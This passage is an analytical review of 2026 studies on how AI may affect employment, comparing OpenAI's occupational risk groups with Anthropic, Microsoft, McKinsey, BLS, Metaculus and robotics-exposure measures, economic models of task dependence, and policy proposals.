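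AI has had no clear effect on employment in Europe so far. Bick and colleagues compared industries in 29 European countries and found that employment grew slightly less between 2022 and 2025 in industries that used AI more. An additional 10 percentage points of adoption was associated with 0.4% to 1.3% less growth, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, the same industries had tended to grow faster than others, though that pattern was not robust either. The change is worth watching, but it could be due to chance or the pandemic.

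The same comparison found that output per worker grew faster where more firms used AI. Each additional 10 percentage points of adoption went with roughly 2 to 5 percentage points more growth in total from 2022 to 2024. If productivity rises and employment doesn't fall much, output must be growing. Richmond's scale effect would produce this pattern, but it could also appear because industries with rising demand buy new technology sooner.

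Results from the European Central Bank's (ECB) surveys of firms look more encouraging. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used answers from about 5,000 firms in the euro area. Two-thirds reported that their employees used AI, far more than the 20% above, probably because the ECB's definition includes rare and experimental use. Firms that used AI were no more or less likely to add staff than those that didn't, but heavy users were about 4% more likely to add staff, and firms that invested in AI were nearly 2% more likely. Small firms accounted for this effect.

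Richmond cites these results in the European report but omits the less reassuring finding that firms using AI to cut labor costs hire less and lay off more. Only 15% of firms that use AI gave cutting labor costs as a reason for using it, too few to outweigh the others. But these are the most relevant firms in the survey for Richmond's higher-automation group, and their number could grow as AI improves.

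Firms that use AI heavily also expect to keep growing. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and investing in AI*, found that these firms planned to increase employment over the next year by 1.3 percentage points more than similar firms without AI. AI may not be the cause, because ambitious firms may be more likely both to expand and to try new technology. But more than a quarter of German firms expect AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to an Ifo Institute study reported in Aaj News' *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now* (2026).

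The ECB surveys don't show whom firms hire. A firm that took on two experienced engineers and stopped recruiting trainees would count as adding staff. This matters because the clearest signs of trouble in the United States concern young workers. Chatterji told the ECB's forum on 30 June that jobs data contradict the fear of AI unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears* (2026). The European data are evidence against large job losses so far, but they can't rule out fewer openings for beginners or losses in particular occupations.

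In June 2026, a Brussels workshop of economists, civil servants and civil society groups named junior job vacancies as one of the four most important indicators for Europe to track. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) describe the workshop in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* and warn that people often treat a job's exposure to AI as its risk of displacement. They agree with OpenAI on this point but are more critical of AI companies, which hold the only comprehensive usage data, benefit when AI at work seems inevitable, and publish their own forecasts and policy advice.

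Goodger and Wierzbicka don't discuss the framework, but the criticism applies to it. Outsiders can now attempt a rough check with OpenAI's October data on work activities by country, for example by comparing Swedish and Greek use of ChatGPT for the same activities. A proper comparison of the four groups would still need the unpublished classifications and task-level data.

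## How other 2026 measures rank the same jobs

Several other organizations have scored the jobs that OpenAI sorted, or forecast how many people will do them. Some track what people use AI for, while others predict employment, so two measures can disagree about a job without either being wrong. Many of the measures also use the same data, so agreement between them may not be independent confirmation.

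### What people use Claude for

Anthropic's observed exposure, from March 2026, estimates how much of a job consists of tasks that people already use Claude for at work. It gives more weight to tasks that they hand over completely. Each O\*NET task gets a score, which Mouchel and colleagues write out as a product of three numbers:

task score = usage (1 or 0) × feasibility (1 or 0) × automation weight (0.5 to 1).

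Usage is 1 if the Claude data contain at least 100 work-related cases of the task. Feasibility is 1 if the 2023 labels rate the task as exposed. The automation weight is 0.5 if people only use Claude as an assistant and 1 if Claude does the task on its own. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of the time spent on each.

The invented teacher from earlier spends 8 of 40 hours planning lessons and 6 marking. Suppose thousands of teachers plan lessons with Claude's help, but the data contain only 60 cases of marking, all fully automated. Planning then counts as 4 hours and marking as zero, so the score is 4/40, or 10%. With another 40 cases of marking, all 6 hours would count and the score would jump to 10/40, or 25%. OpenAI's realized exposure has no such threshold and would rise more gradually.

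Computer programmers score highest, at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data-entry keyers at 67.1%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Occupations that score zero, such as cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, employ 30% of workers. Computer and mathematical jobs average only 33%, although the 2023 labels put their theoretical exposure at 94%.

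Anthropic compared the observed exposure scores with government employment projections as an outside check. Projected growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure. An occupation at 75% would be projected to grow about 4.5 percentage points less over the decade than one at zero. This relationship is weak, but the 2023 labels alone have no relationship with projected growth.

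### What people ask Copilot to do

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, measures how well AI handles the activities that make up a job. It uses about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, separately for the user's goal and for what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user is solving a computer problem while the AI is giving technical advice.

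The applicability score adds up an occupation's activities:

applicability = sum of (importance × completion rate × scope), for activities with at least 0.05% of use.

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the task. Scope is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work. The researchers calculate one score for user goals and one for AI actions, then average them.

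Suppose a job has three equally important activities. The first has a completion rate of 90% and a scope of 60%, and the second has a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50%. The third is too rare in the data to meet the 0.05% threshold, so it counts as zero. The job scores (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.31. If the second also fell just below the threshold, the score would drop to 0.18.

A score of 0.31 therefore doesn't mean AI can do 31% of the job, and it isn't comparable with a 31% from Anthropic. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the threshold because it separated occupations well, and they consider comparisons between jobs more meaningful than the scores themselves. They also warn against assuming that jobs will be lost when people delegate work to AI. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number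 of tellers rose.

The 2024 data are old for a study of AI, and scores rose even within those nine months as people used Copilot for a wider range of tasks. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to early 2026 data from Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, where 82% to 89% of use is for work. These data should reduce the problem of studying jobs through a consumer chatbot, but they still leave out AI features that work directly inside a document or inbox, such as a button in Outlook that summarizes an email thread.

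### Three forecasts of employment

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimates that roughly 11 million US workers, about 7% of employees, may have to change occupations over the next decade (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*). The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how much that reduces demand for labor.

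These moves are the net result of much larger changes that partly cancel out. In the McKinsey model, automation reduces demand for labor by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while growth in AI and the wider economy adds more than 40 million. For example, suppose two occupations have 100 workers each. Automation removes 30 jobs' worth of work from the first and 10 from the second, while new demand adds 10 to the first and 35 to the second. The first occupation shrinks by 20 jobs and the second grows by 25, so only 20 people have to move, although automation removed 40 jobs' worth of work.

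OpenAI's 27 million high-risk jobs include jobs that people will keep, so McKinsey's smaller figure of 11 million is not necessarily more optimistic. If all 11 million came from OpenAI's high-risk group, about four in ten workers in that group would have to leave. But some would come from elsewhere, since McKinsey also expects declines in transportation and counts other kinds of automation besides AI.

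The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment for each occupation. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that total employment will grow 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, but that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%. BLS's *Fastest declining occupations* projects that the number of data-entry keyers will fall 25.5%, from 131,800 to 98,200.

These projections are a poor guide to how much AI could disrupt employment because BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. The full-employment assumption rules out mass unemployment, so if AI made every industry more productive at the same rate, projected output would rise but projected employment wouldn't change. BLS acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

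Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gives the most direct forecasts of job losses. Its *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that forecasters expect total employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, with a 17.2% decline in the most exposed occupations and 4.6% growth in the least exposed.

The central forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put employment of software developers 1.4% below its 2025 level in 2027, 6.7% below in 2030 and 10.4% below in 2035. The forecast declines for lawyers and law clerks are smaller, at 0.5% by 2030 and 5.2% by 2035. The published range for developers in 2035 is wide, from a 31.8% fall to a 4.9% rise.

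The Metaculus overview shows declines of 4.5% for developers and 12.7% for lawyers, which reverses the order of the two jobs. This may be because it uses a different target year or round of forecasts, but it would be unwise to rely on either ranking.

### Seven jobs compared

| Job | OpenAI group | Anthropic: observed exposure | Tomlinson and colleagues: applicability (wider group) | BLS: change, 2025–35 | Metaculus: change by 2035 |
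|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry keyer | High automation risk | 67% | 0.25 | −25.5% | — |
| Customer service representative | High automation risk | 70% | 0.33 | −4.0%† | — |
| Software developer | Will reorganize (Axios: grow) | 75% (programmers) | 0.29 | +7.3%† | −10.4% |
| Lawyer | Will reorganize | — | 0.17 | — | −5.2% |
| Court reporter | — | — | 0.38 | — | — |
| Schoolteacher | Will reorganize (Axios: less immediate change) | — | 0.18 | — | −3.6%‡ |
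| Nurse | — | — | 0.13 | +8.0%† | +13.2%‡ |

*A dash marks a job for which the publications cited here give no figure. † Figure for the wider occupational group. ‡ From the Metaculus overview, possibly for a different year. McKinsey's results are for broad groups, so they are not in the table.*

Data entry looks vulnerable on almost every measure, but its Microsoft score is lower than those for customer service and computer work. One reason is that the score covers a large group of office workers, many of whom do little data entry. Another is probably that few people use a free chatbot to process invoices in bulk. Companies can send such documents to Claude automatically, and Anthropic counts that traffic. AI isn't the only reason for the decline that BLS projects. The three occupations above data entry on the BLS list are typists, telephone operators and switchboard operators, which were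 all shrinking long before ChatGPT.

Anthropic increasingly finds the main tasks of customer service representatives in requests that software sends directly to Claude. Its measure can therefore capture automated call centers, which Richmond's check would probably miss. TechInformed reports that BLS expects computers to handle more customer interactions as speech and language technology improves.

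The measures differ most on software jobs. Anthropic's 75% is for computer programmers, a separate and much smaller occupation than software developers, and Claude is especially popular for coding. In the Microsoft data, computer occupations score 0.29, slightly below retail sales workers at 0.30. Retail workers score this high because chatbots are good at explaining products and answering customers' questions, but the score doesn't show whether a shop could do without its sales staff.

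The forecasts for software jobs differ mainly because of their expectations about demand. BLS expects the spread of AI and other digital tools to create more computer jobs. It also assumes that automation will continue at its historical pace, which seems least safe to assume for coding. The Metaculus forecasters expect fewer developers. One professional forecaster in Metaculus' *Software Developers* points out that the job has almost no chance of legal protection. Another thinks AI could become excellent at software development within two years without completely taking over the job. OpenAI's conflicting examples for developers reflect the same uncertainty.

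Low scores in usage data are weak evidence that AI can't do legal work. Legal support workers, who are mostly paralegals, score 0.06 in the Microsoft data, slightly below construction trades workers. The MIT index, which estimates capability, gives paralegals 0.86. Few people were probably preparing court cases with a free chatbot in 2024, and any activity below the threshold counts as zero. Mouchel and colleagues also note that legal professionals use specialized services, which usage data from a general chatbot doesn't cover.

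The need for a person to do lawyers' work may even grow, because a profession under pressure can lobby for new licensing rules. One Metaculus forecaster expects law to be among the first professions to win complete protection from AI through its political influence, even if that makes things worse for everyone else.

Court reporters have the highest Microsoft score in the table only because of how the government classifies them. The current system groups them with media and communication workers, including writers and interpreters, while the previous version grouped them with legal support workers, whose score is 0.06. Neither group average shows much about court reporting. The scores for the occupation itself are no clearer, because the 2023 labels and the calibrated MIT index differ widely.

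Employment forecasts also reflect much more than AI, as those for teachers and nurses show. Forecasters quoted by Metaculus attribute the expected decline in teaching mainly to demographic change and the expected growth in nursing mainly to an aging population. OpenAI's method is meant to isolate the effect of AI, so nursing could belong in the group with less immediate change and still grow by 13%.

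### Low-paid or high-paid work?

The measures also seem to disagree about who is most at risk. Ramírez and colleagues find that more than 70% of workers in declining occupations are in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the workforce. In Anthropic's data, the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47% more than those in jobs with zero exposure. Tomlinson and colleagues find almost no relationship between applicability and pay, with a correlation of 0.13.

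These results may be compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic compares heavy users of AI with a group that includes dishwashers and cooks, so a large pay gap is unsurprising. McKinsey estimates which occupations will shrink after counting new demand, much of it for health care, construction and management. A well-paid financial analyst may use AI heavily and keep the job, while a clerk on half the salary may lose theirs. OpenAI makes the same distinction by putting financial analysts and data-entry clerks in different groups, though both are highly exposed.

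Earlier studies found a stronger link between exposure and pay, and Tomlinson and colleagues think this may be partly because some gave every occupation equal weight. With equal weighting, 5,000 well-paid mathematicians affect the result as much as 3 million cashiers.

### Why agreement can mislead

The best example of shared inputs is BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, which combines five existing measures to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS ranks the occupations on each measure, then takes the median rank from the three measures of theoretical exposure and the median from the two measures of use, Anthropic's and Microsoft's. A clustering algorithm uses these two medians to group the occupations into the four categories.

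Three of the five sources behind the BLS categories depend on the work of Eloundou and colleagues. The first is their own set of scores from 2023. For the second, Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the same rubric. The third is Anthropic's measure, which uses the 2023 labels as a filter. If the rubric scores some kind of work wrongly, the error can enter the BLS categories through all three.

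Taking the median makes this worse, because the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them. When the two theoretical measures that share a rubric give similar ranks, the third has almost no influence, even though it is the most independent of the three. That third measure, by Felten and colleagues, comes from a survey about which human abilities AI relates to. If an occupation ranked at 0.80 and 0.84 on the first two measures and only 0.30 on the third, the median would still be 0.80.

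Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the 2023 labels predict which tasks score above zero in Anthropic's measure. When a task that scores above zero is paired with one that scores zero, the first has the higher label about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Part of this success is automatic, because Anthropic's formula gives a zero to every task that the labels rate as unexposed. Among the remaining tasks, the figure falls to 54%, barely better than chance.

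The labels are still good at identifying work that people seldom bring to Claude. Before any filtering, only about 3% of Claude use involved tasks labeled unexposed. The labels are much worse at predicting which of the other tasks people bring.

Microsoft's score doesn't use the 2023 labels, so its correlation of 0.73 with them is better evidence that both measure something real. But both rely on O\*NET, so they aren't wholly independent. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, makes the same point about the 2023 scores and the Felten index. If court reporters now spend much of their day correcting automatic transcripts and O\*NET doesn't list that task, every measure built on O\*NET will miss it.

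Related measures can still lead to different conclusions. Yu found that jobs with more AI exposure tend to be less dull, dirty or dangerous. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, training and pay, the relationship remained clear with the Felten index but not with the 2023 scores.

Agreement between measures is more convincing when they draw on different evidence. The case that data entry will shrink is fairly strong, because company requests to Claude and decades of employment trends both support it. Metaculus forecasts add less independent evidence than they seem to, because the forecasters can read all the other studies.

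### Choosing a measure

No single ranking is best for every purpose:

- To find out whether AI can speed up the tasks in a job today, use the uncalibrated MIT index.
- To see whether people already hand work to AI, use Anthropic's measure, especially for work that companies can automate with software. It is less reliable for professions with their own specialized tools. Microsoft's score helps more with activities that many jobs share, and it separates helping a worker from doing the task.
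- To judge how many people may work in an occupation in ten years, compare BLS with Metaculus. BLS provides a baseline in which technology advances as it did in the past, while Metaculus allows for a sharper break.
- To plan retraining, start with McKinsey. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven workers would have a route into a growing job with little or no retraining, while almost half would face large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials.
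- To compare exposure across countries, the International Labour Organization (ILO) has a global index by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025). Tomlinson and colleagues describe its method as a combination of worker surveys and AI predictions. It measures potential exposure, so it doesn't forecast job losses.

OpenAI's framework is most useful for explaining why two equally exposed jobs might fare differently, which the other measures mostly don't address. Its results for individual jobs need checking against those measures, which sometimes need checking too. A student considering becoming a paralegal could find a score of 0.06 or 0.86, depending on the measure. The higher score is more relevant to someone who will start work in a few years, because it reflects what AI can do rather than what people asked a free chatbot in 2024.

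## What the method leaves out

Richmond's method adds up an occupation's tasks as if they were independent, then judges each occupation as if the others stayed the same. But a paralegal with an exposure score of 0.86 could end up with a better job, a worse one or none, depending on how the remaining work fits together and on what happens in other occupations. Richmond acknowledges both simplifications and cites two papers on the first. Richmond writes that treating tasks as independent may cause the framework to overstate how far AI replaces people and to miss adoption that comes in jumps.

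### When one task affects the value of another

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so if one part goes badly, the rest is worth little. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Imas sets out the model step by step. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. Output is all the qualities multiplied together. If AI takes over *k* tasks and does each with quality *θ*, the worker has more time for the rest:

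output before = (*a* × *h*/*n*)^*n*

output after = *θ*^*k* × (*a* × *h*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose an adviser has an 8-hour day and four tasks: research, analysis, writing a report and talking to the client. If the adviser spends two hours on a task, its quality is 1, which is also the quality AI achieves.

| Tasks done by AI | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
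|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | — | — | 1 |

Handing over one task more than doubles output here, because the adviser does the other three tasks better. If the tasks were independent, it would let the adviser serve only a third more clients. Output would fall below its old level only if the quality of AI's work on its task dropped below 0.42, which is much worse than the adviser's used to be. Replacing the adviser completely would cut output from 4 to 1, so the firm has a good reason to keep the adviser and perhaps pay them more.

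The table also shows why firms can adopt AI suddenly rather than gradually. The first AI tool adds 1.37 to output and the second adds 1.63. If each costs the equivalent of 1.45, a firm would lose money by buying one but profit from buying both. A small fall in the price of the tools could therefore move the firm from automating none of the job to automating half of it at once.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. That seems right for the value of the remaining work, but the number of jobs also depends on demand. Suppose clients treat a service that is twice as good as if it were twice as much service. With the earlier formula and an elasticity of 0.5, automating one task would leave work for 65% as many advisers as before, compared with 87% if the tasks were independent. With an elasticity of 1.5, there would be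 work for 154% as many, compared with 115%. So Richmond's method could be too optimistic about some occupations with weak demand. But better service often doesn't replace more service. A defendant needs a lawyer no matter how good the lawyer is, and in such cases the freed time may improve the work without removing any jobs.

The example overstates how well the worker does, since eight hours with a client are rarely four times as good as two. Some evidence supports the general idea, though. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that higher average exposure to AI reduced firms' demand for an occupation, but that when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could shift their effort to others, which offset some of the loss. The data end in 2023, so the findings mostly concern older kinds of AI.

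The effect of automation also depends on which tasks remain. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The clerk is left with exceptions, problem-solving and clients, so fewer people qualify for the job and those who do may earn more. If software took over the most expert tasks instead, more people could do the job, and pay might fall while employment rose. Richmond's groups concern only employment, so they can't show that pay could move in the opposite direction.

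### Steps that AI can do in one go

The other paper Richmond cites, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), is about the order in which work is done. Its example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, a person can check the report once instead of the result of every step.

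Suppose each of those three steps takes 40 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes 20 minutes per attempt, whether the attempt covers one step or all three. The AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and a mistake means starting the attempt again. If the data scientist checks each step separately, each takes an average of 20/0.9, or 22 minutes. That saves 44%, so none of the three steps is exposed under the 2023 rubric, which requires a saving of at least half. If the AI does the three steps in a chain and the data scientist checks only the final result, the AI gets all three right 73% of the time (0.9³). The whole chain then takes an average of 20/0.73, or 27 minutes, instead of 120, a saving of 77%.

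When steps are chained, a modest improvement in reliability could also change AI from useless to very useful for this job. If the AI got each step right only half the time, the chain would take 160 minutes, longer than doing the work by hand. If it got each step right 70% of the time, the chain would take 58 minutes.

Exposure scores are probably too low for jobs in which the steps suited to AI follow one another, and too high for jobs in which they are scattered. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can give AI a block of preparation and check the slides at the end. A tutor alternates explanations and examples with questions to the pupil, so there is less to hand over at once. They expect AI to affect tutoring mainly once it can run a whole session. OpenAI gives tutors as an example of a job that will grow with AI. If Demirer and colleagues are right, AI may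 do little to make human tutoring cheaper in the near term, and later it may compete with tutors.

Patterns of AI use fit this account. Demirer and colleagues combined the 2023 exposure ratings with data on Claude use and had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for fewer steps when the exposed steps were more scattered. They were also more likely to use AI for a step if they used it for the neighboring steps. The weak point is that the task order came from a language model, not from observing people at work. Lund and colleagues suggest that job postings and workflow studies could begin to provide better information.

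Firms may also redraw jobs altogether. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) imagines a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could have radiologists supervise the AI as well as consult with other doctors, or it could hire a separate specialist to supervise it. Gans shows that leaving out such changes can bias estimates of AI's effects in either direction, so we can't say in general whether this omission makes Richmond's results too high or too low.

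### Workers who move to other occupations

When an insurance company lays off a clerk, the framework counts the loss in the clerk's occupation but doesn't account for the clerk's search for other work, perhaps in a different occupation. Richmond says the framework doesn't fully capture changes in wages, spillovers between occupations, extra demand for related work, or the effects of changing incomes and prices on the whole economy.

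*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, models several of these effects. It divides jobs into two groups. AI directly affects only the "cognitive" group, which covers management, professional, sales and office work and employs 62% of US workers. As AI takes over tasks there, some workers lose their jobs and look for new ones, but they find it hard to move into the other group. Jobs in that group, such as construction and cleaning, become no more productive, so a richer economy needs more people to do them.

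| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (GDP) | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

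*From Korinek and colleagues. Output and wages are compared with an economy without AI, in which unemployment would be 2.9% for cognitive workers and 3.8% overall.*

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios show that "less immediate change" could be a misleading name, although they aren't forecasts and have no probabilities attached. In the substantial scenario, employment in the other jobs rises by 4.6% from mid-2026 to 2030. An electrician could therefore earn more because of AI without ever using it. A method that looks only at an electrician's own tasks misses this effect, so it probably understates how much the "less immediate change" group will change.

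Wages also influence how many people lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario, if pay in cognitive jobs fell fast enough to keep people employed, it would end up 42% below what it would have been without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, unemployment would reach 24%. Two countries with the same jobs and the same AI could therefore have very different unemployment rates.

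Some displaced workers also have better alternatives than others. In past US data, about 28% of unemployed sales and office workers who found a job took one outside the cognitive group, compared with only 10% of managers and professionals. Richmond suggests concentrating early warnings and help with changing jobs on the high-risk group, which includes many clerks. But displaced lawyers or accountants from the reorganizing group, though fewer, could spend longer out of work.

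The model probably understates the harm from some spillovers. It assumes that someone who changes groups immediately earns the new group's full wage, although people who change occupations often take a pay cut. It also leaves out the effect of layoffs on spending. If thousands of office workers lost their jobs and stopped eating out, restaurants would need fewer waiters, even though waiters' own tasks have little exposure to AI.

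### How small is a 10% gain?

Where people already use AI, it seems to raise productivity by much more than the 10% in Richmond's test. Korinek and colleagues assume current gains of 35% to 57% per task, based on field trials and leading firms, and mention an estimate of roughly fivefold from Claude conversations. People appear to hand over the work in about half of their use of Claude's chat service and three-quarters of the use through other software. When an agent does a whole task, the person only spends time giving instructions and checking the result.

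Richmond's test applies a 10% gain to all exposed work at once, which would reduce the labor needed for the same output by about 4.9% across the economy. That change is between those in the modest and substantial scenarios. In the substantial one, people use AI for 12% of all work by 2030. AI does three-quarters of that work alone and saves about 36% of the time on the rest, so the same output needs about 10% less labor, before counting any new tasks. The equivalent reductions are about 2.5% in the modest scenario and 29% in the extreme one.

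Larger gains matter most for the growth group. Richmond writes that costs could eventually fall so far, and output become so abundant, that this "overwhelms demand elasticity" and employment declines. This table uses the earlier worked example to show how that could happen. In it, 60% of the occupation's time is exposed, the elasticity starts at 1.5, wages are the only cost, and customers get the whole saving. As before, each dollar off the price adds the same number of sales.

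| Gain at exposed tasks | Labor per unit of output | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.5% | 108.2% | 102.3% |
| 57% | 78.3% | 132.6% | 103.8% |
| 123% | 67.0% | 149.6% | 100.1% |
| AI does the exposed tasks alone | 40.0% | 190.0% | 76.0% |

*Illustration, as a percentage of the original level. The 57% and 123% gains are those in the substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030.*

The occupation passes Richmond's test, and its employment keeps growing for a while. Once AI more than doubles productivity at the exposed tasks, the extra jobs disappear. If AI takes over those tasks completely, a quarter of the original jobs are lost too, even though sales almost double. The 12% share of jobs in the growth group is therefore probably too high if AI becomes very capable. New uses for the cheaper service could change this result, but the 10% test can't predict whether they will appear.

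Richmond considers this possibility important for the long run but doesn't know how soon it could happen. The three scenarios roughly span published predictions, which range from small effects, expected by some economists, to runaway AI progress. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults. Of these, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario.

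### Robots and the other 46%

Both the framework and the Korinek scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics. This omission matters most for the 46% of jobs with less immediate change, many of which are in that group because they involve physical work that language models can't do, such as laying bricks or carrying plates.

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) ranks 774 occupations by how closely they match what robots might do. It lists 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to the 52 human abilities in O\*NET, and occupations that rely more on the closely related abilities score higher.

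The ranking of 22 broad job families by robot exposure is almost the reverse of a ranking by AI exposure, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI. Among individual occupations, truck drivers rank 7th for robot exposure and telemarketers 772nd.

OpenAI's group with less immediate change looks much less uniform on this measure. Construction jobs, which include roofers and laborers, score about 1.1 standard deviations above the average occupation. Food service is only 0.2 above it, and health care support, which includes home health aides, is about average. Progress in robotics could therefore put pressure on some jobs in the 46% while others remain hard to automate.

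Sartor and colleagues describe the index as an upper bound, not a forecast of how many jobs robots will take, because it ignores cost, safety rules and what today's robots can do. Airline pilots rank 14th, for example, although the law and passengers' fears keep them in the cockpit. The researchers recommend using only the ranking, because a language model can put occupations in the right order and still score them at the wrong level. A separate 2026 index by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, which Sartor and colleagues also describe, is a better guide to the next few years because it rates whether robots that developers have already demonstrated can do each physical task.

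Trucking could change sooner than most physical work. Imas points out that firms have more reason to automate a job with few tasks. A $10 million system that takes over the only task still needing a person saves the firm the whole wage, but if 19 other tasks remain, the firm still has to employ someone. Long-haul drivers mostly drive, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks commercially on limited routes. Roughly 3 million Americans drive trucks, which is about 4% of the group with less immediate change if all of them are in it.

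Robots could also weaken the most hopeful part of the Korinek scenarios, in which wages outside cognitive work rise because the economy needs more people for jobs that AI doesn't affect. If robots took over warehouse work or driving while offices were cutting staff, displaced clerks would have fewer jobs to move into.

### Does a near-term map need to answer all this?

OpenAI can reply that it set out to map only the next few years. Richmond says that forecasting further ahead is very difficult and that progress in robotics could change which jobs physically need a person. Richmond also says that nobody should treat the low-change jobs as permanently safe.

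The method can reasonably leave out most robots for now, because fitting a robot into a workplace is still slow and expensive. A roofer, for example, probably doesn't need a different classification for 2027. The method can also reasonably leave out changes in what counts as an occupation, since these may take many years.

The method works less well for tasks that depend on each other, because people already organize work this way. The link between neighboring tasks already appears in data on Claude use, and a firm could automate several steps at once next year. Spillovers should stay small while few people lose their jobs, but young people who can't get a first job in exposed work already have to look elsewhere.

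The reply is weakest on the size of the shock. Richmond's demand estimates are for two to three years ahead, which from April 2026 means 2028 or 2029. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ until 2027, then diverge quickly. OpenAI could cover more of the range of scenarios by repeating the sorting with gains of 30%, 60% and 120% and listing the occupations that leave the growth group.

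## Using the results in policy and planning

Governments can't wait for a perfect classification before they decide how to help people who lose work to AI. Richmond gives separate advice for each group in the US report:

- High automation risk: early warning of job losses, help with changing jobs, and retraining, preferably for work where people remain essential.
- Will reorganize: staffing standards, professional guidance and other rules on workload, quality of service and workers' autonomy.
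- Grow with AI: more capacity and wider access to these jobs and services, partly through changes in how governments buy services and how insurers pay for them.
- Less immediate change: better measurement and continued monitoring.

Some of the growth that Richmond expects may depend on governments following this advice. If an insurer pays a fixed fee for each counseling session, a counselor who saves time with AI has little reason to charge patients less, so lower costs bring in few new patients. The insurer could change that by paying for something other than sessions. Staffing standards, however, can keep a service expensive. A minimum number of nurses per patient protects patients as well as jobs, but a similar rule for routine legal work would mostly protect lawyers' jobs.

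Richmond asks readers to consider these ideas alongside *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's wider set of policy proposals. Chatterji describes those proposals as an attempt to start a debate.

The advice for Europe focuses more on institutions. Richmond wants the EU to expand the AI Observatory, which it announced in its Apply AI Strategy, so that it combines current data on vacancies, wages, skills, training and moves between jobs. Each member state would use this data in a national readiness plan covering public employment services, talks between employers and unions, and "flexicurity" (flexible rules on hiring and firing, with generous support for people between jobs). Workers in the reorganizing and higher-automation groups would get career guidance, training that fits around a job, and income support where they need it. Richmond also recommends basic AI literacy for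 everyone and pilot projects to find out which kinds of help raise earnings. These ideas are preliminary, and Richmond promises to develop them into concrete recommendations.

### Do governments need a forecast for each occupation?

Independent proposals from autumn 2026 share OpenAI's view that governments should prepare now. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify failing to help workers today. Evermore (2026) likewise writes in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* that governments can act without knowing how many jobs AI will displace or how fast.

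The proposals differ in how narrowly they target help. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* is close to OpenAI's position. It expects uneven effects, so it favors targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". A government doesn't need a list of vulnerable occupations to provide this, because it can see who has lost a job.

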